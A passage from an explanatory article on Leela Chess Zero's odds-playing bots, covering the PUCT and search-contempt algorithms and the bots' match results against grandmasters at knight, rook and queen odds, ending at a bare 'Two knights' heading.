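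Leela's search picks which move to follow with a rule called PUCT. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, gives it in the form that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, used. In position s, the search follows the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + U(s, a)

where

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions reached through the move so far, from the point of view of the side to move. P(s, a) is the probability the network gave the move before any search. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has followed the move, N(s) is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. U shrinks as the search follows the move more often.

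The same rule applies at the opponent's turn. An odds network might give the obvious human reply a probability of 90% and the refutation, the reply that defeats Leela's trap, a probability of 2%. At first nearly all visits go to the obvious reply. But the network's probability affects the choice only through U, which shrinks as the search grows. With a hundred times as many visits in the same proportions, U is a tenth as large. Eventually Q almost entirely determines the choice, most visits go to the refutation, and the search evaluates the trap as a failure.

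The opponent's replies in Leela's search were therefore roughly human when the search was small and became nearly perfect as it grew. Leela's own moves were worse if the search was too small, so each handicap had a best number of nodes per move. Joshi puts this number at about 800 for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. It is lower for larger handicaps, presumably because the players who are an even match for Leela at those handicaps are weaker and overlook more. At the speed of the 2023 knight-odds bot, 800 nodes would take about a thirtieth of a second, and the queen-odds bot could not make good use of more time than that.

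### Search-contempt

Ameya Joshi, an independent researcher, found a way to search more without assuming a stronger opponent. The method, search-contempt, stops improving the opponent's simulated replies after a set number of nodes. The bots began using it at the end of February 2025, and the paper followed in April.

At Leela's own turns the search uses PUCT throughout. At each of the opponent's turns it uses PUCT until the visits to that position reach a limit. It then records how often it has followed each reply and keeps those proportions for the rest of the search. From that point it picks replies at random, with these probabilities:

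probability of reply a = visits to a when the limit was reached / limit

Joshi calls this part Thompson sampling. If the limit is infinite, the search never gets that far, and the method is ordinary PUCT.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the opponent has three replies to one of Leela's moves. After ten visits the search has followed them 6, 3 and 1 times, so it freezes the probabilities at 60%, 30% and 10%. Leela's expected score is 0.5 after the most visited reply, 0.4 after the next and 0 after the last. The move is worth

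0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.42

even though the last reply refutes it. Ordinary search would keep looking and shift its visits towards the refutation. Once 950 of the first 1,000 visits had gone there, the value could be no higher than 0.025. If Leela also has a safe move that trades pieces and leaves an expected score of 0.10 whatever the opponent does, ordinary search will eventually choose the trade. Search-contempt chooses the trap.

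Only the proportions are fixed. The search keeps examining Leela's options after each reply, so the values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0 in the example become more accurate with more nodes. In the notes to the code, amjshl's *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, Joshi describes the limit as roughly the number of nodes the opponent searches, so it should be higher for a stronger opponent. The notes use a limit of 28 for queen odds. notune recommends 40 when Leela has White, with 15,000 nodes in total. With those settings, Leela searches thousands of nodes to choose its own move but assumes that a human's choice on any one turn is based on about 40.

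Joshi tested the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary PUCT | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

The old search peaked at 800 nodes and then got worse, while the new one, search-contempt, kept improving. At 100 nodes, search-contempt already did slightly better than the old search did at any of the three settings. If these percentages are treated as scores, search-contempt's gain at 800 nodes is about 160 Elo points, and the gain from the old search at its best to search-contempt at 20,000 nodes is about 365. The paper doesn't identify the opponent or give the number of games, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are too large to be chance unless the samples were tiny.

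The gain against humans was smaller. Joshi gives about 150 Elo points in online games. An earlier draft, amjshl's *Search-contempt*, gives 100 to 200, and notune gives about 200. None of these sources explains how the gain was measured. A smaller gain is plausible because people vary more than any single opponent program, and a method that relies on predicting mistakes should work best against an opponent with regular habits.

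On the night the method went live, Kaufman (2025) reported in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* that tests against other bots showed a substantial improvement at all four standard handicaps, but he said it remained to be seen how much it would help against people. The same caution applies to most reported gains from later upgrades, because Kaufman chooses upgrades mainly by testing them against human-like networks, the same kind of opponent that the odds networks train on. An upgrade could do well in those tests partly by exploiting habits of the human-like networks that real people don't share.

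Joshi's experiments in ordinary chess show how the limit changes the style of play. The engine played itself 100 times at each of several settings, with 1,000 nodes a move. With ordinary search, most games were drawn after early exchanges. With a limit of 1, decisive games outnumbered draws by more than 2.5 to 1. Low limits produced trapped pieces, long-term sacrifices and short tactics.

One game also shows the risk. White could have kept the position level with a quiet rook move, but search-contempt, with a limit of 5, pushed a pawn instead. On a scale from −1 (lost for White) to 1 (won), the network rated the resulting position at 0.004, practically level, but the true value was about −0.82. An opponent needed to look only a little deeper than the network to find the win.

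Human players noticed this at queen odds. A regular opponent of the bot reported in April 2025 that it occasionally made one-move blunders, sometimes right out of the opening. Kaufman thought the limit of 40 was the likely cause. Under the formula, a reply that the search hasn't followed by the time it reaches the limit gets a probability of zero. The search then never considers that reply again in that position, even if the reply wins a piece immediately. A higher limit would prevent such blunders, but it would also make the engine give up on traps that work. Kaufman thought that to win without a queen, the engine has to assume its opponent plays at a rather low level.

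### Changes since the spring of 2025

Lucario6607 later reduced blunders with a variable version of search-contempt. It divides the nodes between an ordinary search, which catches most of the blunders, and sampling from the frozen replies. The share given to sampling grows as the search continues. But Lucario6607 says the search "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying for tricks. One idea under consideration is to give the simulated human a separate search at each of its turns, so that its replies could not draw on everything Leela has already worked out. Researchers had used such a method to attack KataGo, a leading Go program.

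Other contributors let the engine vary its maximum number of nodes and added endgame tablebases, which are databases of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. The networks changed as well:

- In July 2025 the bot for several missing pieces received a new network for most of its handicaps. Kaufman, in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, estimated the gain at about 100 Elo points against bots that simulate humans.
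- In August 2025 a stronger queen-odds network by a contributor called Naca Fox replaced Noah's.
- In December 2025 the queen-odds bot moved to a network based on BT4, a larger Leela model than its predecessor. It gained about 50 points against other bots, and early results suggested a similar or larger gain against people.

By then the bots had played more than a million games on Lichess, about 698,000 of them at queen odds. In March 2026 they were still running on two of Kaufman's consumer graphics cards, playing up to thirty games at once. Leela averaged one to two seconds a move in the queen-for-knight blitz challenge. According to Leela Chess Zero, the odds project is now independent of the main one, though it builds on the standard engine and networks. Kaufman tunes the bots' settings and writes their opening book, while others do the programming and training.

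### Unfamiliar positions or the wrong aim?

Readers of titotal's post blamed Stockfish's poor play without a queen either on unfamiliar positions or on its assumption that opponents reply perfectly. The work on Leela gives some support to both explanations, but more to the idea that the engine had the wrong aim.

Leela's play with contempt suggests that unfamiliar positions were not the main obstacle. Contempt changed only how the search valued the network's estimates. The network had no training at odds, yet Leela played reasonably without a rook and a knight. If unfamiliar positions had been the main obstacle, contempt should have helped much less.

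Joshi's table is better evidence, because it comes close to a controlled experiment. At 800 nodes the two searches used similar amounts of computing and differed mainly in how they treated the opponent's replies. The win rate rose from 35% with the old search to 58% with the new one. The old search also got worse between 800 and 20,000 nodes, which is hard to explain by unfamiliarity. A deeper search normally compensates for poor judgement of a position, because the engine examines more of what actually happens. Here it did harm, because it turned up more good replies that the opponent would not have found.

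Leela's results without bishops are the best evidence for the other explanation. It did better without a rook and a knight than without bishops, so its difficulty depended on which pieces were missing as well as on their value. If Leela misjudged its own pawns, no model of the opponent could have corrected that.

Still, an odds network doesn't have to train on the exact handicap it will face. The network that improved LeelaPieceOdds in July 2025 had trained at rook odds. It was no better than the existing network at rook odds, but it beat the queen-odds network at handicaps such as two knights or two bishops. The queen-for-knight bot also uses a rook-odds network. The training may carry over because positions with different pieces missing have enough in common, or because the network practiced against human-like opponents.

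In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman argued that avoiding even trades is the best strategy for the side with less material, whoever the opponent is, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. He was disagreeing with a suggestion that the odds bots' style would probably not work so well against other engines. If he is right, some of the improvement came from playing bad positions better in general and had little to do with human weaknesses.

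The odds networks don't show how much each explanation contributes, because they were trained both on positions with pieces missing and against opponents who made human mistakes. A cleaner test would be to train one network on odds games in which both sides play as well as possible, and compare it with a network trained against imitation humans. At queen odds, though, the side without the queen would lose almost every game between strong players, so the network would learn, correctly, that nearly all its positions were lost. Training games need opponents who make mistakes to produce varied results, so at large handicaps it is hard to make an engine familiar with odds positions without also teaching it to exploit errors.

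## How have grandmasters scored with an extra knight?

In March 2024 a strong grandmaster beat Leela comfortably at knight odds, even in blitz. By December another grandmaster with almost the same rating won none of his ten blitz games against it. The main change in between was the odds network. Longer games were harder for the engine, and in January 2025 a 60-year-old grandmaster with an hour on his clock won an eight-game match by one point.

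### Navara against Leela with contempt

David Navara, a Czech grandmaster rated 2688, played ten games against Leela on Lichess on 30 March 2024. Leela used an ordinary network with contempt and ran on a machine with four high-end graphics cards. Sadler (2024) reports in *GM David Navara* that over the previous month the bot had scored 92% in 1,123 games without the queenside knight, against opponents whose Lichess ratings averaged only 2389, and 97% in 245 games without the kingside knight, against opponents averaging only 2306. More than nine in ten of these games were bullet or blitz.

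Navara won 7–3, with six wins, two draws and two losses. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who commentated on the match, reports that Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 games by hand. Navara worked out one solid way to develop his pieces and used it in every game. He also gave himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid lasting weaknesses, and watch the clock.

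Benjamin won the first two games, at 5'+3", so easily that he cut his own time to give Leela a better chance. At 3'+2" he won four games, drew one and lost one, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). He lost one and drew one of the remaining two games, at 3'+1".

Leela took all three of its points after Navara had shortened the games:

- In game 4 Navara was still winning but had very little time left when Leela broke through in the centre.
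- In game 6 he had a knight and pawns against bare pawns, and Leela escaped with a stalemate.
- In game 7, the first at 3'+1", he lost on time in a position that had already turned against him.
- In game 8 he left a bishop undefended, perhaps his only real blunder of the match, and still held the draw.

Leela's performance in the six games at 3'+2" was about 2500 by the Elo formula, not clearly above the level Kaufman remembered for Komodo in blitz a decade earlier. Six games are too few to rank the two engines, but contempt alone had plainly not made Leela too strong for a well-prepared grandmaster.

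### The odds network against Lenderman and Liang

In the autumn of 2024 the developers tested the new odds network under a separate Lichess account. The grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman played 18 unofficial games against it at 15'+10", and Marcogio9 reports that Leela won 14, drew 2 and lost 2, scoring 15 points out of 18. Komodo Dragon had scored 7 out of 21 against grandmasters at the same time control.

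The difference is unlikely to be luck. If the sides had been equal, Leela would have had about a 1 in 500 chance of winning at least 14 of the 16 decisive games. But players have less reason to prepare for unofficial games, or to stop when tired, so the score may exaggerate the engine's lead.

Another grandmaster, an anonymous player from Israel, did much better, losing only 5½–4½. In early December, Kaufman wrote in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* that this was the closest result so far and that nobody had yet made an even score against the knight-odds bot at any time control (Kaufman, 2024). Uri Blass, a regular on the same forum, checked the games and found that one of the losses was at 3'+2". The score at 15'+5" was 4½–4½, and Kaufman accepted the correction.

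The odds network played its first official match against Awonder Liang, an American grandmaster rated 2687 and ranked 42nd in the world. According to *Leela vs GM Awonder Liang* (Marcogio9, 2024), the match would start on 12 December with a time control of 10'+5", which could be changed after each pair of games. Leela would alternate between playing without its queenside knight and without its kingside knight, and the first side to win six games would win the match.

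Leela won the match 9½–4½, with six wins, seven draws and one loss. All six wins came in the ten blitz games at 3'+2", and Liang drew the other four. He won one and drew three of the four games at other time controls, which were presumably the slower ones at the start. If so, he led 2½–1½ before the blitz games.

Navara and Liang had nearly identical ratings, and both played at 3'+2", so their results give a rough measure of the engine's progress. Leela scored 1½ out of 6 against Navara and 8 out of 10 against Liang. By the Elo formula, it went from about 190 points below its opponent to about 240 above, a gain of some 430 points in nine months. With so few games, the gain could be anywhere from about 100 to 750 points from sampling error alone, and Navara may also have prepared more thoroughly than Liang. Even so, the gain is unlikely to be zero. Better hardware probably doesn't explain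 it, because by January the bot was running on a single graphics card and playing up to a dozen games at once.

The Liang match achieved the goal Kaufman had set after the Wirig match in 2021, though only with the help of the blitz games.

### Benjamin with an hour on the clock

The next match tested whether the engine could do the same when the human had more time to think. According to Kaufman (2024), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, no engine had previously tried to give a knight to a grandmaster, or even an International Master, at a time control slower than rapid. The opponent was Joel Benjamin, the former United States champion who had narrowly lost to Rybka in 2007. He was now 60, and his FIDE rating had fallen from a peak of 2620 to 2473. Kaufman still expected him to be harder to beat than a typical 2500 player because he had so much experience playing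 engines at odds.

The organisers first planned a time control of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Benjamin agreed to 60 minutes plus 30 seconds because he didn't think the shorter time would hurt him. He argued that when many moves win, a player mostly needs to check that he hasn't overlooked anything, rather than find the single best move.

In practice games at 10'+3", Benjamin had won 1, drawn 14 and lost 62 against the knight-odds bot, a score of about 10%, and his one win took 129 moves. Blass found 34 losses, 7 draws and no wins among his games from the first weeks of January. Kaufman said this was because he regularly removed unsuccessful lines from the bot's opening book, so it kept getting a little stronger without a new network. He also warned that time pressure had decided many of the practice games and that Benjamin would have about seven times as long in the match.

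They played from 25 to 27 January 2025. Leela had White throughout, alternated between the missing knights and used about a second a move. Benjamin won 4½–3½. The Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress gives most of the details of the individual games:

| Game | Result | How it went | Running score, Benjamin first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benjamin won | closed position | 1–0 |
| 2 | Benjamin won | closed position | 2–0 |
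| 3 | draw | Benjamin could not close the position | 2½–½ |
| 4 | draw | Benjamin had a winning advantage but repeated moves | 3–1 |
| 5 | Leela won | Benjamin miscalculated in the middlegame and lost a piece | 3–2 |
| 6 | draw | Benjamin was ahead in material but repeated moves | 3½–2½ |
| 7 | draw | Benjamin was ahead in material but repeated moves | 4–3 |
| 8 | draw | Leela saved a losing endgame | 4½–3½ |

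In an exchange with Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Kaufman confirms the first two wins, the totals and the last game, which he called a "miracle draw". Only the newspaper places Leela's win in game 5, but Kaufman also puts it after the first day's three games.

The final score probably understates how well Benjamin played. He was leading the match when he repeated moves in games 4, 6 and 7, so a draw suited him. A player who needed to win would have played on, though people tend to lose to the odds bots when they do. VnExpress reports that at one point in the last three games Leela could have forced a draw but played a weaker move that kept some winning chances.

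After the first day the team raised Leela's limit from 20,000 to 30,000 nodes a move, and Leela scored 3–2 in the remaining five games. Kaufman thought this might be a coincidence, and five games are too few to tell. He had more evidence from Lichess, where the bot had since played about 500 games and lost only once, by forfeit when a Windows update restarted the computer. In 186 of those games the opponent's Lichess rating was above 2600. Blass pointed out that before the change a player rated well below 2600 had beaten the bot twice at 15'+10". At the time, before search-contempt, 20,000 nodes was thought to be about the best setting for knight odds, so a large gain from 30,000 would be surprising.

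Which knight the engine gave up seems to have mattered again. Leela scored 2–2 without its kingside knight, so it scored 1½–2½ without its queenside knight. Komodo Dragon had also done better against Wirig without the kingside knight, by a much larger margin, and Kaufman gave much the same reason for the difference in both matches.

By the Elo formula, Leela performed at about 2430 in the match, but with only eight games, its rating could be anywhere from roughly 2260 to 2580. Leela was therefore about as strong as Benjamin at this time control, and either side could have won a rematch. Kaufman concluded that beating grandmasters in a classical match at knight odds was "a realistic near-term goal".

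### Caruana and Nakamura in blitz

The day after the match ended, Fabiano Caruana, then second in the FIDE rankings, played nine games against the same bot at 3'+2" and lost 8½–½. The bot was again missing a knight, but Caruana had less time than the 60-year-old, rated 2473, who had just beaten it.

Lower-ranked players had similar trouble at that speed. By Blass's count, the International Master Mario Villanueva, rated 2454, had won two and lost 169 of his last 177 games against the bot, most of them played at 3'+2". Kaufman calculated from this score that the bot had performed at about 3050 on FIDE's blitz scale. The estimate is imprecise because the score is so lopsided, but it is far above any human's rating.

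Hikaru Nakamura played his match in early May 2025, after the bots had switched to search-contempt. He lost 14–2 over 16 games at 3'+2" (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). He won the first game, drew two, including the last, and lost thirteen, ten of them in a row.

The games were not an ideal test for either side. Nakamura played only against the version without a kingside knight, which is the easier handicap for Leela. He had done almost no opening preparation, and he talked to his audience during the games. Kaufman doubted that the talking hurt his play much, since Nakamura regularly wins online blitz tournaments while doing it. Nakamura had planned to play three games but kept going because he wanted a second win.

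His 12.5% was a good score by comparison. Other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, with no wins. David Paravyan, another strong grandmaster, played well over a hundred blitz games before he won one.

Kaufman first suggested that Nakamura and the bot would be about evenly matched at 10'+5". A reader objected that a 14–2 score implies a gap of 338 Elo points, which seemed too large for extra time to close. Kaufman partly conceded the point in the discussion with Guier (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. He estimated that tripling the time was worth about 200 points, and thought the score might have been 13–3 if Nakamura had not resigned some games early. That score would imply a gap of about 255 points. On these figures, Nakamura would still be 55 points short at 10'+5" and could expect to score about 42%.

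In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero followed the queen-for-knight challenge with one at two-knight odds, presumably because a single extra knight no longer made blitz games competitive.

### How far the engine got in rapid

The results in rapid are more mixed than those in blitz, where the change during 2024 is clear. Lenderman scored 3 out of 18 at 15'+10", and Benjamin 8 out of 77 at 10'+3". But the anonymous Israeli grandmaster scored 4½ out of 9 at 15'+5", and Liang 2½ out of 4 before he switched to blitz.

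Part of the spread in scores comes from differences in the players' strength. Liang was rated 214 points above Benjamin, and if Benjamin's practice score is adjusted for that, the Elo formula predicts about 28% for Liang. He scored 62.5%, but four games are too few to draw much from the difference, and he also had slightly more time. On 14 December, Kaufman wrote in the forum discussion *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Brunetti, 2024) that only strong grandmasters playing rapid could score around 50% or better at rook or knight odds. So by the end of 2024, Leela could probably beat most grandmasters in rapid while playing without a knight, but the best of them could still score about evenly against it.

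The table divides the matches by time control, since their overall scores mix games of very different speeds. The ratings are FIDE's.

| Opponent | Rating | Date | Leela version | Time control | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navara | 2688 | March 2024 | ordinary network with contempt | 5'+3" | 0–2 |
| | | | | 3'+2" | 1½–4½ |
| | | | | 3'+1" | 1½–½ |
| Lenderman (unofficial) | – | autumn 2024 | odds network | 15'+10" | 15–3 |
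| Liang | 2687 | December 2024 | odds network | 10'+5" at the start | 1½–2½ |
| | | | | 3'+2" | 8–2 |
| Benjamin | 2473 | January 2025 | odds network | 60'+30" | 3½–4½ |
| Caruana (informal) | world no. 2 | January 2025 | odds network | 3'+2" | 8½–½ |
| Nakamura | – | May 2025 | odds network with search-contempt | 3'+2" | 14–2 |

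## How have strong players scored with an extra rook, queen or two pieces?

In blitz, Leela can give a rook to the best players in the world and win about three-quarters of the points. It can give its queen to a strong master and score about half. Both scores fall quickly when the human has more time. At the only supervised event at a classical time control, Leela without a rook performed at the level of a FIDE Master.

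### Rook odds in blitz

The rook-odds bot went online on 29 February 2024, when Leela still relied on contempt. The Leela Chess Zero team expected it to play at a Lichess rapid rating of about 2650 with White and 2500 with Black. Good amateurs found it very hard to beat. ArnieChipmunk, a Candidate Master (the FIDE title below FIDE Master), needed almost 100 attempts to win a game against it with Black.

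Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025), played the bot at rook odds at the end of June 2025, about two months after his 14–2 defeat at knight odds. He lost 9½–4½ over 14 games at 3'+2", with two wins, five draws and seven losses. He had White in eight games, so he had the first move as well as the extra rook in more than half the match. Kaufman writes that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose.

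By the Elo formula, the score puts Leela 130 points ahead of Nakamura, compared with 338 at knight odds. Some of that improvement came from playing White. Using Naphthalin's figure of 100 points for colour, having White in eight of fourteen games was worth nearly 60 points on average. The bot had also moved to a faster graphics card since the knight-odds match, but Kaufman thinks this helped it only modestly.

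Luck could explain much of the margin. If the sides had been equal, Leela would still have had about a one in eleven chance of winning at least seven of the nine decisive games. Nakamura said he was "on tilt" after his many losses, meaning too frustrated to play well. Kaufman doubts that this decided the match, because both of Nakamura's wins came near the end.

Pablo Restrepo, a regular on Kaufman's forum with a Lichess rating of 2082, tried the same match in early July. He had White in 11 of his 14 games and lost 11½–2½, with five draws and no wins. In one of the draws, which lasted 125 moves, he blocked the position with pawns and then mostly shuffled his king between g1 and h1. His score of 18% is surprisingly close to Nakamura's 32%, given how much stronger Nakamura is. Evidently, a player who is content with a draw can do well against the bot without being strong enough to beat it.

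Kaufman knew of nobody else who had scored evenly at rook odds against the network then in use at 3'+2" or faster. Leela Chess Zero counts 59 games that the rook-odds bot played against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50 after the search upgrade of February 2025, most of them at 3'+2". Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, a score of 75%. The grandmasters' ratings averaged 2714, and a 75% score adds 195 points, so Leela's performance rating at rook odds is 2909. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 2830 to 3010.

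The 59 games presumably include Nakamura's fourteen. If so, the other top-50 players scored a combined 22%, and Nakamura did better than most of them.

### Jerusalem, November 2025

Online blitz has weaknesses as evidence because the humans have little time to think, may not be trying hard, and might be getting help from an engine. Uri Blass organised and partly funded an event on 29 November 2025 that dealt with all three problems. He had earlier run a similar event with Komodo at knight odds.

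Nineteen players each played two games against the rook-odds bot at the Jerusalem Club, using Lichess, with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move. They generally moved the pieces on real boards and entered each move online only when they were ready. The organizers offered prize money for wins and draws so that everyone would take the games seriously, and the setting ruled out cheating. The bot played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card and moved so quickly that games rarely lasted more than two hours.

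In the first round, 17 players received a rook, and two lower-rated players received two knights. For the second round, the organisers gave only a knight to players who had won, moved one of the losers up to two knights, and gave the rest of the rook-odds players a rook again. In all, there were 31 games at rook odds, five at two-knight odds and two at knight odds.

The 17 rook-odds players had ratings from 1900 to 2463, and the highest rated was International Master Yannay Ben Ari. The others included another International Master, three FIDE Masters and four National Masters (a title awarded by national federations). Twelve of the 17 were between 12 and 23 years old.

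At rook odds Leela scored 22 points out of 31, for the performance rating of 2321 given earlier. Its lead of 155 points over the average opponent comes from turning the Elo formula around:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(22/9) = 155

FIDE requires 30 games and a rating of at least 2300 for the FIDE Master title, so the project unofficially declared that the bot had earned it.

Subtracting the titled players' games from the total leaves 14 games against untitled players. Readers can also calculate each group's average rating from the published performance ratings.

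| Opponents | Games | Leela won | Drawn | Leela lost | Leela's score | Average rating | Leela's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titled | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 68% | about 2290 | 2417 |
| Untitled | 14 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 75% | about 2020 | about 2210 |
| All | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 71% | 2166 | 2321 |

Leela performed about 200 points better against the titled players than against the untitled ones. Leela Chess Zero attributes this pattern to early draws by repetition, which weaker players accept. The draws in Jerusalem don't support that explanation, because the untitled players drew 21% of their games and the titled players drew 29%. The difference in performance could also be chance, which would produce a gap this large in either direction about one time in fourteen.

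Another possibility is that the untitled players were stronger than their ratings. Young players often improve faster than their ratings rise, because a rating changes only when they play rated games. According to the project, the field as a whole was probably underrated for this reason. If the players were on average 50 points stronger than their ratings, Leela's performance rating would also rise by 50, to 2371.

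In one game at rook odds, a player was about to force a draw by repetition when he entered the wrong move online, and the organisers scored the game as a draw.

Two of the five human wins came in the first round, by Ben Ari and by Y. Gurevich, who was rated only 2081. Both then lost to Leela at knight odds. The project took Leela's win against Ben Ari to confirm that a human needs a rating of about 2600 to break even at knight odds in classical chess. One game is very little support for that figure, and ten months earlier Leela had performed at about 2430 against Benjamin at 60'+30".

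Playing without its two knights, Leela won one game, drew three and lost one. The score was even, so its performance rating equals its opponents' average rating, 1743. One of the draws resulted from a computer crash. The position was objectively drawn but probably too difficult for the human to hold, and counting that game as a win for Leela raises its performance rating to 1813.

Both numbers are far lower than the project expected based on faster games. Three of the five games were against 12- and 13-year-olds, and the project suspects that the break-even rating against established adults is closer to 2000. That estimate may be right, but with five games, sampling error alone is more than 200 points in either direction.

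### Queen odds

The queen-odds bot received its own network on 12 November 2024. In about a week, it played 17 one-minute games without a queen against players with Lichess bullet ratings above 2700, winning 14 and drawing 3. It also won 26 of 29 games in which it played without a queen and its opponent moved first.

A one-minute game without an increment suits the engine. Leela moves almost instantly, so it can win by surviving until the human runs out of time. Restrepo describes settling for draws against the bot in positions he was sure he could have won with more time. One of those draws lasted 182 moves.

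Nakamura played one-minute games against Leela at queen odds in late March 2025. According to Kaufman, he split four games while alternating colours, then gave himself White for a "tiebreaker", won it, and called that a match win. Leela had White, as is normal at queen odds, in only two of the five games, and each side won one. The other three were easier for Nakamura because he moved first and Leela's network had trained only as White.

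Kaufman later called the match drawn, and in April gave Nakamura's score over all five games as 50%. That score can't be right if a win followed a 2–2 tie. The discrepancy hardly matters, because five games are too few to show who was stronger.

Longer series gave lower scores. By mid-April, an International Master who plays as Wateenellende had the best score over at least ten one-minute games with Leela as White, at almost 35%. Another player, who had a Lichess bullet rating above 3200 and was probably a strong grandmaster, scored 20%. Kaufman estimated from such figures that Nakamura would score about 40% with Black.

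Results in slower blitz were erratic. On 18 March 2025 the International Master and streamer Levy Rozman beat the bot 3–2 at 5'+3". That month the Russian grandmaster Andrey Belozerov, rated 2400 by FIDE, lost 14½–½ at 3'+2", a score Kaufman couldn't explain and called absurd. Jaan Ehlvest, who had faced Rybka in 2007, was 63 and rated 2532 when he later played at 3'+0" with an extra queen. He lost 3–1, though he moved faster than he needed to.

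Another member of the forum had seen videos of grandmasters losing with an extra queen, and tried the same odds against the engine built into Lichess, a version of Stockfish 14 at its highest level. He won 10–0 in one-minute games and wondered why anyone struggled. He then found the right bot, Leela, and with an extra queen and five minutes a game, he lost four games and drew one. He put his own bullet rating at 2200 to 2300, so he was a much better player than titotal, who had also found Stockfish without a queen easy to beat.

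At the beginning of April 2025 Kaufman estimated the FIDE rating a human needed to score 50% with an extra queen when Leela had White:

| Time control | Break-even rating (FIDE) |
|---|---|
| 1'+0" | about Nakamura's level |
| 1'+1" | about 2550 |
| 3'+2" or 5'+0" | about 2350 |

One extra second a move therefore lowered the required strength from that of the world's best bullet player to that of an ordinary grandmaster. With the increment, the human can no longer lose on time just because the game is long.

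The figure of 2350 for 3'+2" is less certain than it looks. A survey of the bot's games in March and April gave a break-even rating of 2767 on Lichess's blitz scale. Subtracting 278 points, the gap between the Lichess and FIDE blitz scales in the queen-for-knight challenge, gives about 2490. This conversion is rough, because the gap may well be different at other levels. In December 2025 the Leela Chess Zero project said that a human needed "close to IM-level strength" to break even at queen odds in blitz, which falls between the two estimates.

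Players needed much less strength to beat Leela in rapid games than in blitz. In November 2024, the queen-odds leaderboard rated Leela with White at 2316 for 5'+3", 2110 for 10'+5" and 1948 for 15'+10", on the leaderboard's own scale. Its rating was thus nearly 370 points lower when the human had about three times as long. At that time, players below master level could beat it in rapid, though usually not in blitz.

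Blass objected to the idea of a single break-even rating. He pointed to a FIDE Master rated 2340 who had won his last nine games against the queen-odds bot at 2'+3". He argued that playing with an extra queen is "not exactly chess", so some players below 2200 might score more than half in blitz while others above 2400 might not.

Belozerov's result supports him. If the break-even rating was 2350, a player rated 2400 should have scored about 57%, or between eight and nine points out of 15, but Belozerov scored only half a point. Kaufman himself said that good players improve as they play the bot more, by learning to be careful and to simplify. A break-even rating at queen odds is therefore an average over players with very different amounts of practice, and it predicts any one player's score badly.

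### Queen for knight

Queen-for-knight odds are a nominal handicap of six points, more than a rook but less than a queen. Few people played the bot for this handicap until March 2026, when Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat it. Entrants had to reveal their identity and have an established Lichess blitz rating above 2500. To win, they had to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive games within 16 hours, with Leela playing White. Kaufman reserved the right to withhold the prize from anyone he suspected of using an engine, but Leela Chess Zero reports that no such case arose.

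The time control was at first 3'+0", with 2'+1" and 1'+2" as alternatives. Several International Masters and a grandmaster played Leela on the first day. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against these strong players, so Kaufman also allowed 3'+1", and almost everyone switched to it. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and in a game that long, an extra second per move adds more than a minute to a player's three.

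Kaufman mentions in his exchange with Whittington, in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), that the International Master Kacper Drozdowski had the best result at the faster limits, with 8 points out of 30. The grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan, Max Warmerdam and Jorden van Foreest also failed at those limits, though van Foreest played only three games. Gabuzyan tried again at 3'+1", and the English grandmaster Keith Arkell also played at that limit, but neither came close to an even score.

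Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize on 18 March. His total score was 20–14, although he lost more games than he won on his first day. He said that playing one-minute games against the full queen-odds bot had helped him a lot.

International Master Felix Xie was the runner-up, scoring 25–32 (44%). Drozdowski and Vincent Rothuis scored around 30% at 3'+1", and everyone else scored well below that.

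Xiong's margin is small enough that it could be partly luck. If he and the bot had been equal and no game had ended in a draw, he would have scored at least 20 out of 34 about one time in five. His blitz rating is better evidence that he was the favourite, because it is more than 100 points above the bot's performance of 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale.

However, all the other players rated above the bot's performance scored below 50%. Several participants found it fairly easy to draw by repetition, but draws didn't help much because only a winning score earned a prize.

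Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objected that bullet and blitz prove nothing because blind errors are too easy to make at that speed. He asked for games of thirty minutes or an hour. Kaufman agreed that longer games at smaller odds would be more interesting, but said that titled players rarely agree to play them for modest prizes. Undetected cheating also becomes more likely as the time limit increases. He suggested estimating the bot's performance in long games by subtracting "several hundred elo" from its performance at 3'+1".

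Kaufman also argued that a strong grandmaster at 3'+1" plays about as well as a typical 2200-rated player at 30'+10". If so, the blitz results still show how well the engine does against play of roughly that quality, but not how a grandmaster would do with an hour on the clock. Jerusalem provided that kind of test at rook odds, but there has been no comparable event at queen for knight. Since the queen-odds bot's results fall so fast in rapid, grandmasters would probably have little trouble with a queen for a knight in a slow game.

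### Two knights

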